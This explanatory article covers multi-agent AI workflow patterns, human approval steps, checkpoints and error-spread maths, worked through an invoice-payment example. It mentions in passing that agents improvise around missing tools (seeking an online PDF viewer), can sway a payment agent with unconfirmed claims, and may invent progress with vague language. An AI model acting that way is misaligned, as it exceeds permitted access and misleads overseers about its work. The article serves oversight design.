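# Multi-agent workflow topologies and human oversight

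## How multi-agent workflows are built and how tasks move through them

A multi-agent workflow is a software system in which several AI agents each do part of a task and pass on their results. Either fixed rules or a language model determines which agent works next. Developers build these workflows for customer support, document processing, programming and web research. How they connect the agents affects how far one agent's mistake can spread and where a person can step in.

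A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a database search, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Developers call these actions tool calls. A workflow consists of the agents, the connections between them and the rules that decide which one runs next. Its topology is the pattern of connections, which can be drawn as a graph of agents and links. Many workflows also have an orchestrator, an agent or an ordinary program that assigns work to the other agents and collects their results.

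In an invented example, a cleaning company sends an office an invoice for 4,800 euros, for twelve visits at 400 euros each. The contract provides for ten visits a month. The company notes at the foot of the invoice that the building manager ordered two extra visits by telephone. The office has four software agents to handle the invoice: a reader, a matcher that compares it with the contract, a query agent that sends a query if the two disagree, and a payer.

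### Why developers divide tasks, and what division costs

One agent could do all four jobs, but its instructions would have to cover scanned layouts, contract terms, letters to suppliers and the bank's payment system, and at every step it would have to choose among the tools for all four. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal et al., 2024) describes a team of five agents from Microsoft Research that splits this choice into two steps. An orchestrator picks the agent with the right broad skill, such as web browsing, and that agent picks from its own short list of actions, such as clicking or scrolling. The paper suggests that this hierarchy may be easier for language models to reason about. It also favors the design because a developer can add or remove an agent without rewriting the rest.

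Dividing work among agents can also save time, since agents that don't need each other's results can work in parallel. Another reason to divide it is that a model's context, the text it has in front of it when it writes, is limited, and the quality of the work can suffer before the context is full. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which presents a multi-agent system for mathematical research, reports that long contexts bring "fuzzy memory" and drifting attention. A separate matcher can read forty pages of contract in its own context and pass on only three lines.

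Those three lines are also a drawback, because every message between agents omits some of what its sender knew, and the receiver cannot tell what is missing. If the reader reports "4,800 euros, cleaning, twelve visits" but drops the line about the telephone order, the matcher finds a discrepancy of 800 euros and no sign that an explanation exists. Magentic-One limits communication in the same way by design. Its orchestrator cannot operate a web page directly, so it sends an instruction to the browsing agent and gets back a screenshot and a written description. Fourney and colleagues compare this arrangement to technical support by telephone.

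Coordination also has drawbacks. Magentic-One compared better with rival systems on hard tasks than on easy ones. Fourney and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that planning and delegating help with long tasks but mostly add opportunities for error on short ones.

### Control, information and permissions

A workflow has at least three graphs, but a diagram of it usually has only one set of arrows, so readers can easily infer more from the arrows than they show. The control graph records which agents can run after which others. The information graph records which agents receive messages from which others. The permission graph records what each agent can do in the outside world, such as sending e-mail or moving money.

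Group chat, in which agents write in one shared conversation, shows how much the control graph, the information graph and permissions can differ. In Microsoft's version, the control graph is a star, with an orchestrator in the middle that repeatedly picks a speaker and receives its reply. After each turn, the orchestrator also broadcasts the reply to all the other agents, so the information graph links every agent to every other. Permissions match neither graph, since only the payer in the invoice example would hold the bank tool.

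In the star, the query agent can't call the payer directly, but its messages will still be in the payer's context the next time the payer runs. Agents also share context in the handoff pattern, where they pass control directly to one another. A developer can restrict which agents may hand over to which, but Microsoft notes that these restrictions apply only to who takes over next, and that all the agents stay connected in a mesh so that they can share the conversation.

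Permissions are an incomplete safeguard because an agent can influence actions it can't carry out itself. Withholding the bank tool from the query agent prevents it from paying, but it can still write "the building manager has confirmed the extra visits" into a conversation that the payer reads. The permission graph shows which agent can carry out an action, and finding everyone who can influence that action also requires the information graph.

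Agents can sometimes work around a missing permission. Fourney and colleagues removed agents from Magentic-One, one skill at a time, to measure what each contributed, and found that the remaining agents improvised. The file-reading agent read a program and predicted its output when the two coding agents were gone. When the file-reading agent was removed, the others looked for an online PDF viewer. That workaround might worry an accounts department, since it could mean uploading an invoice to a third-party website.

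### The five patterns in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Developers built teams of language models for some years before a standard list of arrangements emerged. AutoGen, a Microsoft library, treats a multi-agent program as a conversation among agents. MetaGPT, from 2023, gives its agents the job titles of a software company and has them pass written specifications from one to the next. ChatDev, from the same year, divides software development into phases and has a pair of agents discuss each one.

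By May 2025 Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel* (2025) offered five ready-made patterns: sequential, concurrent, group chat, handoff and Magentic. Agent Framework, Microsoft's later toolkit, includes the same five. *Introduction to Microsoft Agent Framework* traces the toolkit's orchestration features to AutoGen. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) reports that the patterns reached version 1.0 in July 2026 in both Python and .NET, the two platforms the toolkit supports. Developers can also build a graph by hand from executors, which do the work, and edges, which carry messages. Each pattern is a prebuilt graph of these parts, so a developer who needs something the pattern doesn't offer can rewire it.

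### Sequential pipeline

In a sequential pipeline, the developer lists the agents in order, and each runs once in that order. The models' output does not affect which agent runs next.

By default, each agent receives the original input and every reply so far. The developer can change one setting so that each agent receives only the previous agent's reply, which Microsoft recommends for translation chains and step-by-step refinement, where earlier turns might distract. In the invoice example, if the original input includes the invoice text, the default lets the payer find the line about the telephone order even if the reader ignored it. With the narrower setting, once one agent leaves the line out, later agents can't see it.

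The run ends when the last agent has replied, and in the Python version that reply is the entire output. In Microsoft's sample, for example, a writer agent drafts a slogan for a cheap electric bicycle, a reviewer agent comments on it, and the program prints the comments but not the slogan. Developers can choose to show the earlier steps, but by default a person who checks only the output sees very little of how it was produced.

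In the invoice example, the reader, matcher, query agent and payer run in this order whatever the matcher finds. A correct invoice still goes through the query agent, which has nothing to ask. The cleaning company's invoice is a bigger problem, because the query agent drafts its question and the payer's turn comes immediately afterwards, before anyone has answered. The payer can be instructed to withhold payment in such a case, but whether the money is sent then depends on a model reading the conversation correctly.

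A conditional edge, a link that ordinary code opens only if a test succeeds, is more reliable. In this case, the test is whether the matcher has reported a match. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) explains that agents exchange chat messages but the test needs structured data, so the developer must write an extra step to convert the matcher's prose.

### Concurrent pattern

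Microsoft illustrates the concurrent pattern with the same three translation agents and instructions it uses for the pipeline, changing only the topology. Each agent must name the language of its input and then translate it into its target language (French, Spanish or English). In the pipeline, the French agent receives "Hello, world!", the Spanish agent receives French, and the English agent receives Spanish. In the concurrent version, all three report that the input is English.

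Every agent in this pattern receives the same input at the same time and works without seeing the others' replies. The developer fixes both the list of agents and the step that combines their answers, so no one has to choose which agent goes next. *Workflow fundamentals in Microsoft Agent Framework* describes this combining step, the aggregator, as running only after every agent has produced an output. By default, the aggregator then returns all the replies as a list, and the run ends.

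When the branches' outputs are returned as a list, the reader has to resolve any contradictions. Developers who want a single answer write their own aggregator, a function that Microsoft (2025) calls the critical component of the pattern because it has to reconcile the outputs, often by a vote. In one of Microsoft's samples, the aggregator is a language model instructed to merge the last messages from a market researcher, a marketer and a legal reviewer in under 200 words. A legal warning reaches the user only if the model includes it in that summary.

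The four invoice jobs must run in sequence because each needs the result of the one before, but the checks inside the matching job can run in parallel. Suppose three matchers compare the invoice with the contract at the same time, one checking the price per visit, one the supplier's bank account and one the number of visits. If two find nothing wrong and the third objects, a majority vote would approve the payment. A single objection should stop the payment here, but the parallel pattern doesn't include that rule, so the designer has to add it.

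The payer should also come after the aggregator, not among the parallel agents. Microsoft's *Use concurrent orchestration* recommends against running agents in parallel when they cannot reliably coordinate changes to external systems. Three matchers with access to the bank could pay the cleaning company three times.

Even when agents work separately, their errors may not be independent. For example, three copies of one model can all misread the same digit in a blurred scan.

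### Group chat

In a group chat, the orchestrator picks every speaker. It may be code that calls on each agent in turn, code that looks for a phrase such as "I have finished" in the last message, or a language model with instructions about who should speak when. The developer fixes the participants, the selection method and the stopping conditions. If the orchestrator is a language model, the order of speakers is not known before the run.

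All participants see the full history. Each keeps its own copy, and the orchestrator updates every copy after each turn.

Microsoft's samples show several ways to end the conversation. The simplest is a maximum number of turns. In another, a model acting as orchestrator determines when the work is done, and a hard limit of four agent messages ends the chat if the model fails to stop it. A third ends the chat as soon as the reviewer's latest message contains the word "approve". Because this test only searches for text, "I cannot approve this" would also end the chat. This hardly matters in a slogan-writing exercise, but if a developer copied the sample into a payment system, it could treat a refusal as approval.

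This pattern lets agents return to earlier work, whereas in the pipeline the reader had only one turn. The reader posts its figures, the matcher replies that the contract covers only ten visits, and the orchestrator gives the reader another turn. The reader goes back to the scan, finds the line about the telephone order and posts it, which gives the query agent a precise question to ask the building manager.

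However, every participant reads every message. The payer's context fills up with the dispute about visit counts, including any early misreading that a later message corrected. The orchestrator can also pick any participant at any time, so the topology doesn't prevent it from calling on the payer too soon.

### Handoff

In the handoff pattern, agents pass control directly to one another, without an orchestrator. The developer specifies the agents, which one starts, and the directed links between them. Control can pass only along these links. The framework gives each agent a tool for each of its outgoing links, and when the agent calls one, the framework moves control to the agent at the other end. The tool's description states when to use it, so a developer can attach the reason "suspected return fraud or abuse" to one link without changing the agent's general instructions. Microsoft describes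 this as routing by the agents within a topology set by the developer.

The two versions have different defaults, which matters for control. In .NET, a link exists only if the developer declares it, while in Python, if the developer declares no links, every agent can hand over to every other.

Handoff resembles the basic orchestrator-with-workers pattern, another common arrangement, in which a main agent calls other agents as if they were tools. The main agent delegates a subtask, may pass along only the information it considers relevant, and regains control when the subtask is done. After a handoff, however, the new agent keeps control and is responsible for the whole task until it passes it on.

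The new agent receives user messages and the messages other agents broadcast, but not their tool calls or the results. Microsoft writes that the new agent has "full context of what has been done so far", and mentions this omission only in a note further down. If the matcher looked up the contract with a database tool, the payer sees the matcher's sentence about the contract but not the contract itself. The software thus loses information in the same way as the lossy summary, and if the matcher's sentence is wrong, the payer receives nothing to check it against.

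A handoff run has no fixed last step. When the active agent replies without handing over to another agent, the framework requests input from the user. When an agent with no outgoing links finishes its turn, the workflow ends and returns the conversation as its output. The Python version also lets developers program stopping conditions and has an experimental autonomous mode. In this mode, the framework replies in the user's place with a message that the user did not respond and the agent should continue. Developers can cap the number of these turns for each agent.

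For the invoice, a careful developer would link the reader to the matcher, the matcher to both the payer and the query agent, and the query agent back to the matcher. The payer would have no outgoing links. Only the matcher links to the payer, so neither the reader nor the query agent can start a payment by handing over too early. When the query agent asks about the two extra visits and stops, the workflow waits for a person to answer, as the office wants. In autonomous mode, the query agent would receive the stock reply and continue. The links limit where a misjudgement can originate, but the matcher still decides by its own reading whether the invoice matches, and the links don't prevent it from getting that wrong.

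### Magentic: an orchestrator that plans

Magentic is the planning variant of the orchestrator-with-workers pattern, and its design comes from Magentic-One. Microsoft calls the orchestrator a "manager" and describes Magentic as group chat with a much more capable manager. The developer supplies a goal, a set of specialists and some limits, and the orchestrator works out the steps.

The original system had four agents under the orchestrator. One operated a web browser, one read files, one wrote code, and one ran the code without using a language model. The orchestrator kept two written records, which Fourney and colleagues call ledgers, one for each of its two loops.

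The outer loop maintains the task ledger. Before anything else happens, the orchestrator sorts what it has into facts that are given or verified, facts to look up, facts to derive by calculation or reasoning, and educated guesses. Only then does it read the descriptions of its agents and write a plan in ordinary language, with an agent assigned to each step. For the invoice the ledger might look like this:

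- Given: the supplier bills twelve visits at 400 euros, 4,800 in total.
- To look up: the number of visits and the price in the contract.
- To derive: the difference between the amount billed and the amount agreed.
- Guess: someone ordered extra visits.
- Plan: the reader extracts the figures, the matcher compares them with the contract, the query agent asks the building manager about any difference, the payer pays the confirmed amount.

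A model often has a half-remembered answer. Listing guesses separately from facts lets it offer that answer, marked as a guess, for the agents to fall back on if they get stuck. This works only if the orchestrator sorts the entries correctly. If it lists "the building manager ordered two extra visits" as a given fact because that appears on the invoice, the agents have no reason to check whether the manager did.

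The inner loop carries out the plan. In each round, the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions: whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should go next, and what to ask that agent. A counter goes up whenever the team is repeating itself or not making progress. In the 2024 experiments, when the count exceeded two, the orchestrator left the loop, reflected on what had gone wrong, updated the task ledger and wrote a new plan. All agents then cleared their contexts and started again. When the orchestrator judges the task complete, or the run hits a limit on time or attempts, it reviews the full transcript and the ledger and reports an answer or its best guess.

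Fourney and colleagues describe the plan as a hint that neither the orchestrator nor the other agents have to follow exactly. Microsoft also says that everything between the goal and the answer is up to the orchestrator. The guardrails are numerical limits, such as the ten rounds, three stalls in a row and two resets allowed in a sample configuration.

These limits stop a run from going on forever, but they treat a round in which money moves the same as a harmless one. Suppose the payer has sent the 4,800 euros and the bank's confirmation fails to arrive. The team stalls, the orchestrator replans, and every agent starts again with an empty context. This reset doesn't reverse the payment, and unless the orchestrator has recorded it in the task ledger, the new plan may well include a second one.

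Later systems have changed the ledgers in two ways. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user works out the plan with the orchestrator and must approve any new plan. This is one of several kinds of approval step that developers can add to these patterns. In *MechMath Agent Team*, the "task ledger" is a stricter table, separate from the agents' conversation, that lists an identifier, description, owner and status for each task. Automatic checks ensure that every pending task has an owner and every blocked task is traceable. The stated aim is to keep agents from using vague language to invent progress. Magentic-One lacks these checks and relies on the orchestrator to judge progress from the ledger and the conversation. However, the checks cover only whether the table is complete, not whether a task marked "done" was done well.

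When Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with AutoGen's plain group chat selector, performance on one set of test questions fell by 31%. The change removed the ledgers, planning, loop detection and explicit instructions all at once, so the result doesn't show how much planning alone contributes. Microsoft warns that nobody has tested how well the pattern performs with teams other than the original one, so an office that builds an invoice team on it would have to test that itself.

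Side by side, the five patterns compare as follows.

| Pattern | Who chooses the next agent | What each agent receives | How the run ends | What the developer fixes beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | Nobody; the developer's list sets the order | The whole conversation so far, or only the previous reply | The last agent replies | Agents, order, how much context to pass on |
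| Concurrent | Nobody; all agents start together | The same original input, without the other agents' replies | All agents have replied and the aggregator has combined the results | Agents and aggregator |
| Group chat | The orchestrator, by rotation, code or a model's choice | Every message in the shared conversation | A turn limit or a stopping condition | Agents, selection method, stopping condition |
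| Handoff | The active agent, along the permitted links | All user and agent messages, without tool calls or their results | A terminal agent finishes or, in Python, a stopping condition applies; a reply without a handoff pauses the run for the user | Agents, starting agent, permitted links (in Python, all links if the developer declares none) |
| Magentic | The orchestrator, after checking progress each round | The shared conversation plus an instruction from the orchestrator; in the original system, contexts start empty after each new plan | The orchestrator judges the task complete, or the run reaches a limit | Agents, goal, limits on rounds, stalls and resets |

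## Loops, approval steps and what they let a person control

A conditional link tests the current state of the run to determine the next step. For example, it might let the payer run only if the matcher has reported a match. A conditional link that leads back to an earlier step forms a loop, and one whose test is a question to a person forms an approval step. Developers can add either to any of the five patterns.

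### Tests that choose the next step

The simplest tests are a few lines of code. In an example from Microsoft's *Understand agent orchestration*, a booking program looks for hotel rooms, and if there are none, a conditional link leads to a step that suggests other dates or places. A link can also have several possible destinations, so that VIP customers go to a premium service and everyone else goes to the standard one. Code can run both tests because the booking system already holds the number of free rooms and the customer's status as data.

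Often, though, the data come from a model. Microsoft's *Edges* builds a program that sorts e-mail. A spam-detection agent reads each message and returns a record with a yes-or-no field for spam, a reason and the original text. If the field is "no", code sends the message to an assistant agent, which drafts a reply. If it is "yes", code sends the message to a handler that marks it as spam. The code routes every "no" the same way, so if the agent mistakes a fraudulent message for a genuine one, the assistant drafts a reply to it.

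The program also has to handle replies that the code can't read. In the Python sample, both links use the same test with opposite expected answers. An unreadable reply fails the test on both, so both links stay closed. The run ends when no step has any work left, so the e-mail would drop out of the system without being answered or marked as spam. An invoice lost this way would go unpaid until the supplier complained. The office would want another link that sends unreadable replies to a person.

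For the cleaning company's invoice, the office could use all three kinds of test. Code can multiply ten visits by 400 euros and find that the invoice exceeds the contract by 800 euros. A model can judge whether the note about the telephone order explains the difference. Someone has to ask the building manager whether they made that call, because the invoice can't confirm it.

According to Microsoft's *Use group chat orchestration*, in each round of a group chat the orchestrator first checks whether it needs input from a person and then whether the conversation should end. It chooses the next speaker only if the chat continues. A developer can therefore have the orchestrator ask a person a question before the chat closes, while another round is still possible.

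### The maker-checker loop

In a maker-checker loop, one agent writes a draft and another reviews it. The reviewer sends the draft back with criticism until it passes or the loop stops for another reason. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* describes this as a kind of group chat in which the agents take formal turns. In the invoice office, the matcher could draft a settlement ("pay 4,000 euros, query 800") and a checker could compare it with the invoice and the contract.

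The loop should normally end when the draft passes. In AG2's *Feedback Loop*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent toolkit, the reviewer approves a draft by calling a tool that sets a "done" flag, and code ends the loop when it finds the flag set. Although a model still decides whether to call the tool, this is safer than the Microsoft sample that searches the reviewer's message for the word "approve", where "I cannot approve this" would also end the loop.

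A round limit stops the loop when the two agents can't agree. AG2's sample allows ten turns and labels the outcome "approved" or "max_iterations". These labels are worth copying because if a loop returned only its latest draft, the payer couldn't tell whether the checker had accepted the settlement or rejected it ten times.

Developers can also set a budget in money, time or tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Microsoft warns that agents' contexts grow as they accumulate information. The tenth round may therefore cost far more than the first, so a round limit controls cost only loosely.

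When a loop reaches its limit, the workflow can escalate the case to a person, ideally with the checker's objections attached, or return the best draft so far. Escalation is usually the right choice for a payment, though returning the best draft might be enough for a slogan.

Loops can also arise without anyone designing them. In the handoff version of the invoice workflow, the matcher and the query agent link to each other, so they could pass the invoice back and forth indefinitely. Microsoft advises against the handoff pattern when this back-and-forth is hard to avoid, and against group chat when the orchestrator has no objective way to tell that the task is complete. It also suggests keeping group chats to three agents or fewer, because larger groups are harder to control.

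### What extra tries do to errors

If a checker misses some mistakes, each resubmitted draft is another chance for a mistake to get past it. How much this matters depends on whether the new draft is a new attempt or largely repeats the previous one.

As an invented example, suppose a maker's drafts are wrong 30% of the time, and the checker rejects 70% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones. On the first try, the checker accepts a wrong draft in 9% of tasks (30% of 30%) and a right draft in 63% (90% of 70%). It rejects the draft in the remaining 28%.

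If three tries are allowed and each redraft has the same 30% chance of being wrong, whatever went wrong before, 28% of tasks reach a second round and 28% of those, or about 8% of all tasks, reach a third. A wrong draft is therefore accepted on 9% × (1 + 0.28 + 0.28²) of tasks, or about 12%. Only 0.28³ of tasks, about 2%, end without an accepted draft.

The result changes if the same 30% of tasks are wrong on every try. This could happen if the reader misread the number of visits and the maker kept reusing that number. The checker then has to reject the wrong draft in all three reviews to keep it out, which has a 34% chance (0.7³). In the other 66% of these tasks, a wrong draft gets through, or about 20% of all tasks.

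| | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong | No accepted draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| Three tries, independent redrafts | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Three tries, same tasks wrong every time | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The loop gets more tasks finished, but it doesn't make an accepted draft more trustworthy, even with independent redrafts. One accepted draft in eight is wrong after the first round (9 out of 72), and that proportion stays the same however many rounds follow. With persistent errors, it rises to more than one in five after three tries. The share of all tasks that end in a wrong acceptance after *n* tries is then 30% × (1 − 0.7ⁿ), so ten tries would let through 29%, almost all of the 30% that have errors.

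The persistent case assumes that the checker judges each draft afresh. If it always reached the same verdict on the same mistake, it would accept the same 9% of wrong drafts after three tries as after one. Both calculations also leave out that good criticism can make a second draft better than the first. A developer therefore needs to know what changes between tries. If the checker's objection sends the reader back to the scanned invoice, the next draft is a real second chance, but if the maker only rewords a settlement based on the same misread figure, the persistent calculation is closer to the truth.

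The same numbers illustrate the trade-off in choosing when to involve a person. With persistent errors, escalating after the first rejection gives a person 28 of a hundred invoices to review and lets 9 wrong settlements through. Escalating after the third rejection reduces the reviews to about 10 but lets about 20 wrong settlements through.

### How the software waits for a person

An approval step has to save the state of the run, pause, show someone the proposal and continue using their answer. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a step sends a request, and the application around the workflow, such as a web page or a chat window, displays it. The framework then delivers the answer to the step that sent the request.

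This mechanism does not ensure that a person gave the answer. Microsoft's sample code for approving tool calls automatically approves every request so that the demonstration can run by itself. A developer who copied it unchanged would have an approval step in which no person reviews the requests.

People may take days to reply, and the program may restart in the meantime. The framework runs a workflow in rounds, and when every step in a round has finished, it can save a checkpoint with the state of all the steps, the messages waiting for the next round and any unanswered requests. After a restart, it sends the unanswered requests again, so the question to the building manager isn't lost.

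Resuming a paused run from a checkpoint works only if the developer sets it up properly. Microsoft offers checkpoint storage on disk, in a cloud database, or in memory, where checkpoints are lost when the program closes. Steps that developers write themselves need extra code to save and restore their own data. Microsoft also warns that only authorized services and users should have access to the storage. A resumed run continues from whatever the checkpoint contains, including an amount someone altered during the pause.

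LangGraph, a rival toolkit from the company LangChain, pauses a run with a function called "interrupt". A developer can place it almost anywhere in a step, even inside a tool. It saves the state, passes the proposal to the application and waits without a time limit. When someone resumes the run under the same identifier, their answer becomes the function's result. A missing reply never counts as approval, but an invoice can stay in the queue forever unless the developer adds a reminder.

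When a person answers an approval request in LangGraph, the software restarts the paused step from the beginning, so anything the step did before the pause happens twice. If the step e-mails the supplier before asking for approval, the supplier gets two e-mails. If it sends the money first, the office may pay twice. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause, or designing them so that a repeat has no further effect. For example, the bank could refuse a second payment with the same reference number. This protection is also useful after approval, because a step that fails just after paying may pay again when the software retries it.

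Asking several questions in one step creates another risk. LangGraph matches answers to questions by order, so if the code skips a question when the step runs again, an answer can be attached to the wrong question. "Yes, the extra visits took place" might then count as "yes, pay the invoice". LangChain tells developers to keep the order the same on every run. Questions from parallel branches can arrive at the same time, and the developer can use an identifier to pair each answer with its question.

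An approval can also rest on outdated information. Suppose the workflow proposes a payment on Monday, the supplier sends a corrected invoice on Wednesday and the accountant approves Monday's proposal on Friday. LangChain advises rereading outside information after a long pause, before acting on it. If a company records approvals in a separate system, LangChain advises looking up the decision there and treating the resumed run only as a sign that the operator has returned. A changed request then needs a new approval, so permission to pay 4,000 euros doesn't cover a payment of 4,800.

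### Where to place the approval step

In the Magentic pattern, a person can review the orchestrator's plan before any agent starts work. They either approve it or send comments, which the orchestrator uses to write a new plan. Microsoft turns this review on by default in .NET and off in Python. At the first review, the person can still change everything, including the goal, the order of the steps and the agents involved.

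The plan the person approves is quite vague, however. A step like "The payer pays the confirmed amount" doesn't include an amount, and the orchestrator can depart from the plan later. A worker agent may also treat the orchestrator's instructions as if the user had authorized them because, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out, they take the place of the user's message in the worker's context. If the team stalls and the orchestrator replans, the person gets another review, this time with the progress ledger. By then the agents may have taken actions that a new plan can't reverse.

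The developer can require approval for each call to the bank tool. When an agent tries to make a payment, the run pauses and a person sees the proposed call, including the amount and the account number. They can accept or refuse it, and in LangGraph they can also edit it, for instance by reducing the payment to 4,000 euros. The approval step applies however the run reached the tool, even if a group chat orchestrator calls on the payer agent too early.

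An approval step protects only the tools marked as requiring approval. If the e-mail tool is unmarked, an agent can still promise the supplier the full 4,800 euros. Other work may also continue while a request awaits approval, since Microsoft's framework pauses the run only when no other path is open. The details of a bank transfer don't show whether the company owes the money, so the accountant needs the invoice and the contract on the same screen.

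The framework can pause between two agents and show a person the first agent's reply before the next agent sees it. The person can send comments back to the same agent for rework or approve the reply, which releases it to the next agent. This lets the person correct an intermediate result before anything else depends on it. Microsoft gives the example of a law firm with four agents in a row. The first picks a contract template for the right jurisdiction, and the others adapt the clauses, check them against regulations and assess the risks. If a lawyer catches a wrong template right after the first step, only that step needs repeating, instead of all four if the mistake is found at the end.

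Omissions are harder to catch here, because a reply that leaves out the telephone order looks complete to anyone who hasn't opened the invoice. Automatic gates can be used at the same point, but omissions are also hard for them to catch if they check only the reply.

The handoff pattern already pauses for the user when the active agent doesn't hand over. Microsoft (2026) notes that a developer can connect another step to receive control instead, so the person may not get a turn. Tool approval still works in this pattern.

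When a person reviews only the final output, one review covers the whole run, and the reviewer can edit the result, reject it or ask for another attempt. This suits work whose only product is a document, such as the law firm's contract. A final review would come too late for the invoice, because the output would be a report that the payer has sent the money. With Python's default settings for a pipeline, the reviewer would see only the last agent's reply, not the matcher's reasoning.

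With **escalation on a trigger**, most runs proceed without a person and pause only in certain cases. In Microsoft's fraud-detection example, a high-risk assessment suspends the run until an analyst approves or rejects the recommendation, and the run then continues from its checkpoint. The analyst can prevent the action only in cases that set off the trigger, so a fraud that the agents rate as low-risk never reaches the analyst.

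Triggers written in code are easier to predict. The invoice office could escalate every invoice that differs from the contract, every new bank account and every maker-checker loop that runs out of tries. Each additional trigger gives reviewers more work, and a tired reviewer is a weaker safeguard. For this office, a sensible combination would be to have a person review the matcher's result whenever the figures disagree and approve every call to the bank tool. The review lets a person decide what the company owes, and the approval prevents an earlier misjudgment from leading directly to a payment.

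### Controllability and observability

Controllability is how far a person can predict, pause, redirect and undo what a workflow does. Observability is how far a person can see what each agent received, did and passed on. Neither has a standard unit, but one can ask the same questions of any workflow:

- Is the path known beforehand?
- Can the run pause without losing its state?
- Can someone correct one step without disturbing the others?
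- Can someone undo the workflow's actions?
- Can someone trace a result to the agent responsible?

Pausing a workflow depends more on checkpoints than on topology. The patterns differ mainly in when the framework can save a checkpoint. In the concurrent pattern, for instance, all the agents run in the same round, so the framework can't save one until the slowest agent finishes.

No pattern makes actions reversible. Microsoft lets developers return to an earlier checkpoint and run the workflow from there, which is useful for correcting a faulty step. But neither this nor a reset in the Magentic pattern reverses a payment, and the workflow may make the same payment again when it reruns.

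Working out how a run produced a result requires a trace, the full record of the run's messages, tool calls and results. Without such a record, an investigator has only the conversation. Agent Framework can produce a trace entry for every step, and Microsoft's fraud-detection example also keeps structured logs of every agent call and model response.

The table below answers the questions for each of the five patterns. The answers are based on the patterns' documented designs, not on measurements of running systems, and assume that the developer has turned on checkpoints.

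| Pattern | Is the path known beforehand? | When can the run pause without losing state? | Can someone correct one step alone? | What might need undoing? | Can someone trace a result to an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | Yes | Between any two agents | Yes, but all later agents must run again | Anything agents did before someone noticed the error | Yes, if the developer keeps the intermediate replies |
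| Concurrent | Yes, except for the order in which agents finish | Before the agents start, or after all of them finish | Yes; only that agent and the aggregator must run again | Possibly conflicting actions by several agents | Yes, until the aggregator merges the replies |
| Group chat | Yes if speakers rotate; no if a model chooses them | Between turns | Hardly, because every agent has read the faulty message | Usually little, because the agents mostly just talk | Every message has an author, but its influence is hard to establish |
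| Handoff | No, only the permitted transfers | Between turns, including when the workflow waits for the user | Partly; a person can correct the active agent, but the faulty message remains | Actions by any agent that has had control | Partly; the conversation shows each agent's messages, but only the trace shows its tool results |
| Magentic | No, only the limits on rounds, stalls and resets | Between rounds and at plan reviews | Partly; a person can revise the plan, but other steps may change with it | Potentially a lot, because agents usually have tools that change outside systems | Partly; the ledgers show who received which instruction, but the orchestrator writes the answer |

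Microsoft recommends group chat for its transparency, since everything the agents and people write ends up in a single thread. The thread shows who wrote what, but if a payment agent sends the wrong amount after reading thirty messages, the thread doesn't show which messages led to the error, and several may have repeated the same misreading.

The Magentic pattern has the least predictable path, and its agents typically have the most power to change things outside the workflow. In Microsoft's example, a team of agents fixes server outages. The orchestrator writes approval points into the plan and can bring in an agent that reverses a faulty software update. These precautions are useful, but the orchestrator chooses when to include them. If the developer marks the repair tools as requiring approval, the run must stop for a person to approve their use, even when the orchestrator hasn't planned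 an approval point.

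## Mathematical models of how errors spread

The simplest model of errors in a workflow is a chain in which every stage must be right. Suppose five agents run in a sequential pipeline, each does its part correctly 95% of the time, and no agent repairs a mistake it receives. The final result is right 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%. With ten agents, the figure is about 60%.

Repair greatly improves accuracy. If each agent corrects half of the mistakes it receives, and its corrections introduce no new ones, the five-agent pipeline is right about 91% of the time. Adding more agents hardly lowers that figure, because they then remove old mistakes about as fast as they add new ones. But an agent can't restore a detail, such as the telephone order, if it sees only a summary that omits it.

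### Voting and common-cause errors

Another defense is to have several agents do the same job and take a vote. Suppose three matchers each reach a wrong verdict on 20% of invoices, independently, and make the same error whenever they are wrong. All three are wrong on 0.8% of invoices (0.2³) and exactly two are wrong on 9.6% (3 × 0.2² × 0.8), so the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, half as often as a single matcher.

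Now suppose the reader gives all three matchers a wrong number of visits on 10% of invoices, and none of them can detect the error. The vote is always wrong on those invoices and wrong on 10.4% of the rest. The overall error rate is 10% + 90% × 10.4%, or about 19%.

| Matchers voting | Majority wrong if the input is always right | Majority wrong if the shared input is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
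| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 6% | 15% |
| 11 | 1% | 11% |

A common-cause error is a mistake that several agents share because they have the same model, source or upstream input. Extra matchers remove nearly all of the independent error but none of the common-cause error, so the last column never falls below 10%. Adding agents further upstream can reduce error more. Two more matchers lower the 19% to 15%, while two more readers, with a vote on the number of visits before the three matchers start, lower it to about 13%. This assumes that the readers misread invoices independently, but three copies of one language model may make the same mistake when they read the same blurred scan.

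A shared cause of error doesn't always limit how accurate a majority vote can become. *Odds Law* (2026) includes a proof that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which the shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If a blurred scan raises each matcher's error rate from 20% to only 40%, enough matchers can still outvote the mistakes. If it raises the rate to 60%, adding matchers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

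In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions to measure how often they fail together. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Upgrading every voter to a better model may therefore reduce a team's mistakes but increase the proportion that its members share.

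Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority gained almost nothing. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. This number describes how far the models find the same cases hard, with 0 for independence and 1 for identical judgments. In a simplified version of their model, with equally accurate voters, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

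Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where *p* is each voter's accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 14%. Three independent voters with the same accuracy would do better, at 10%.

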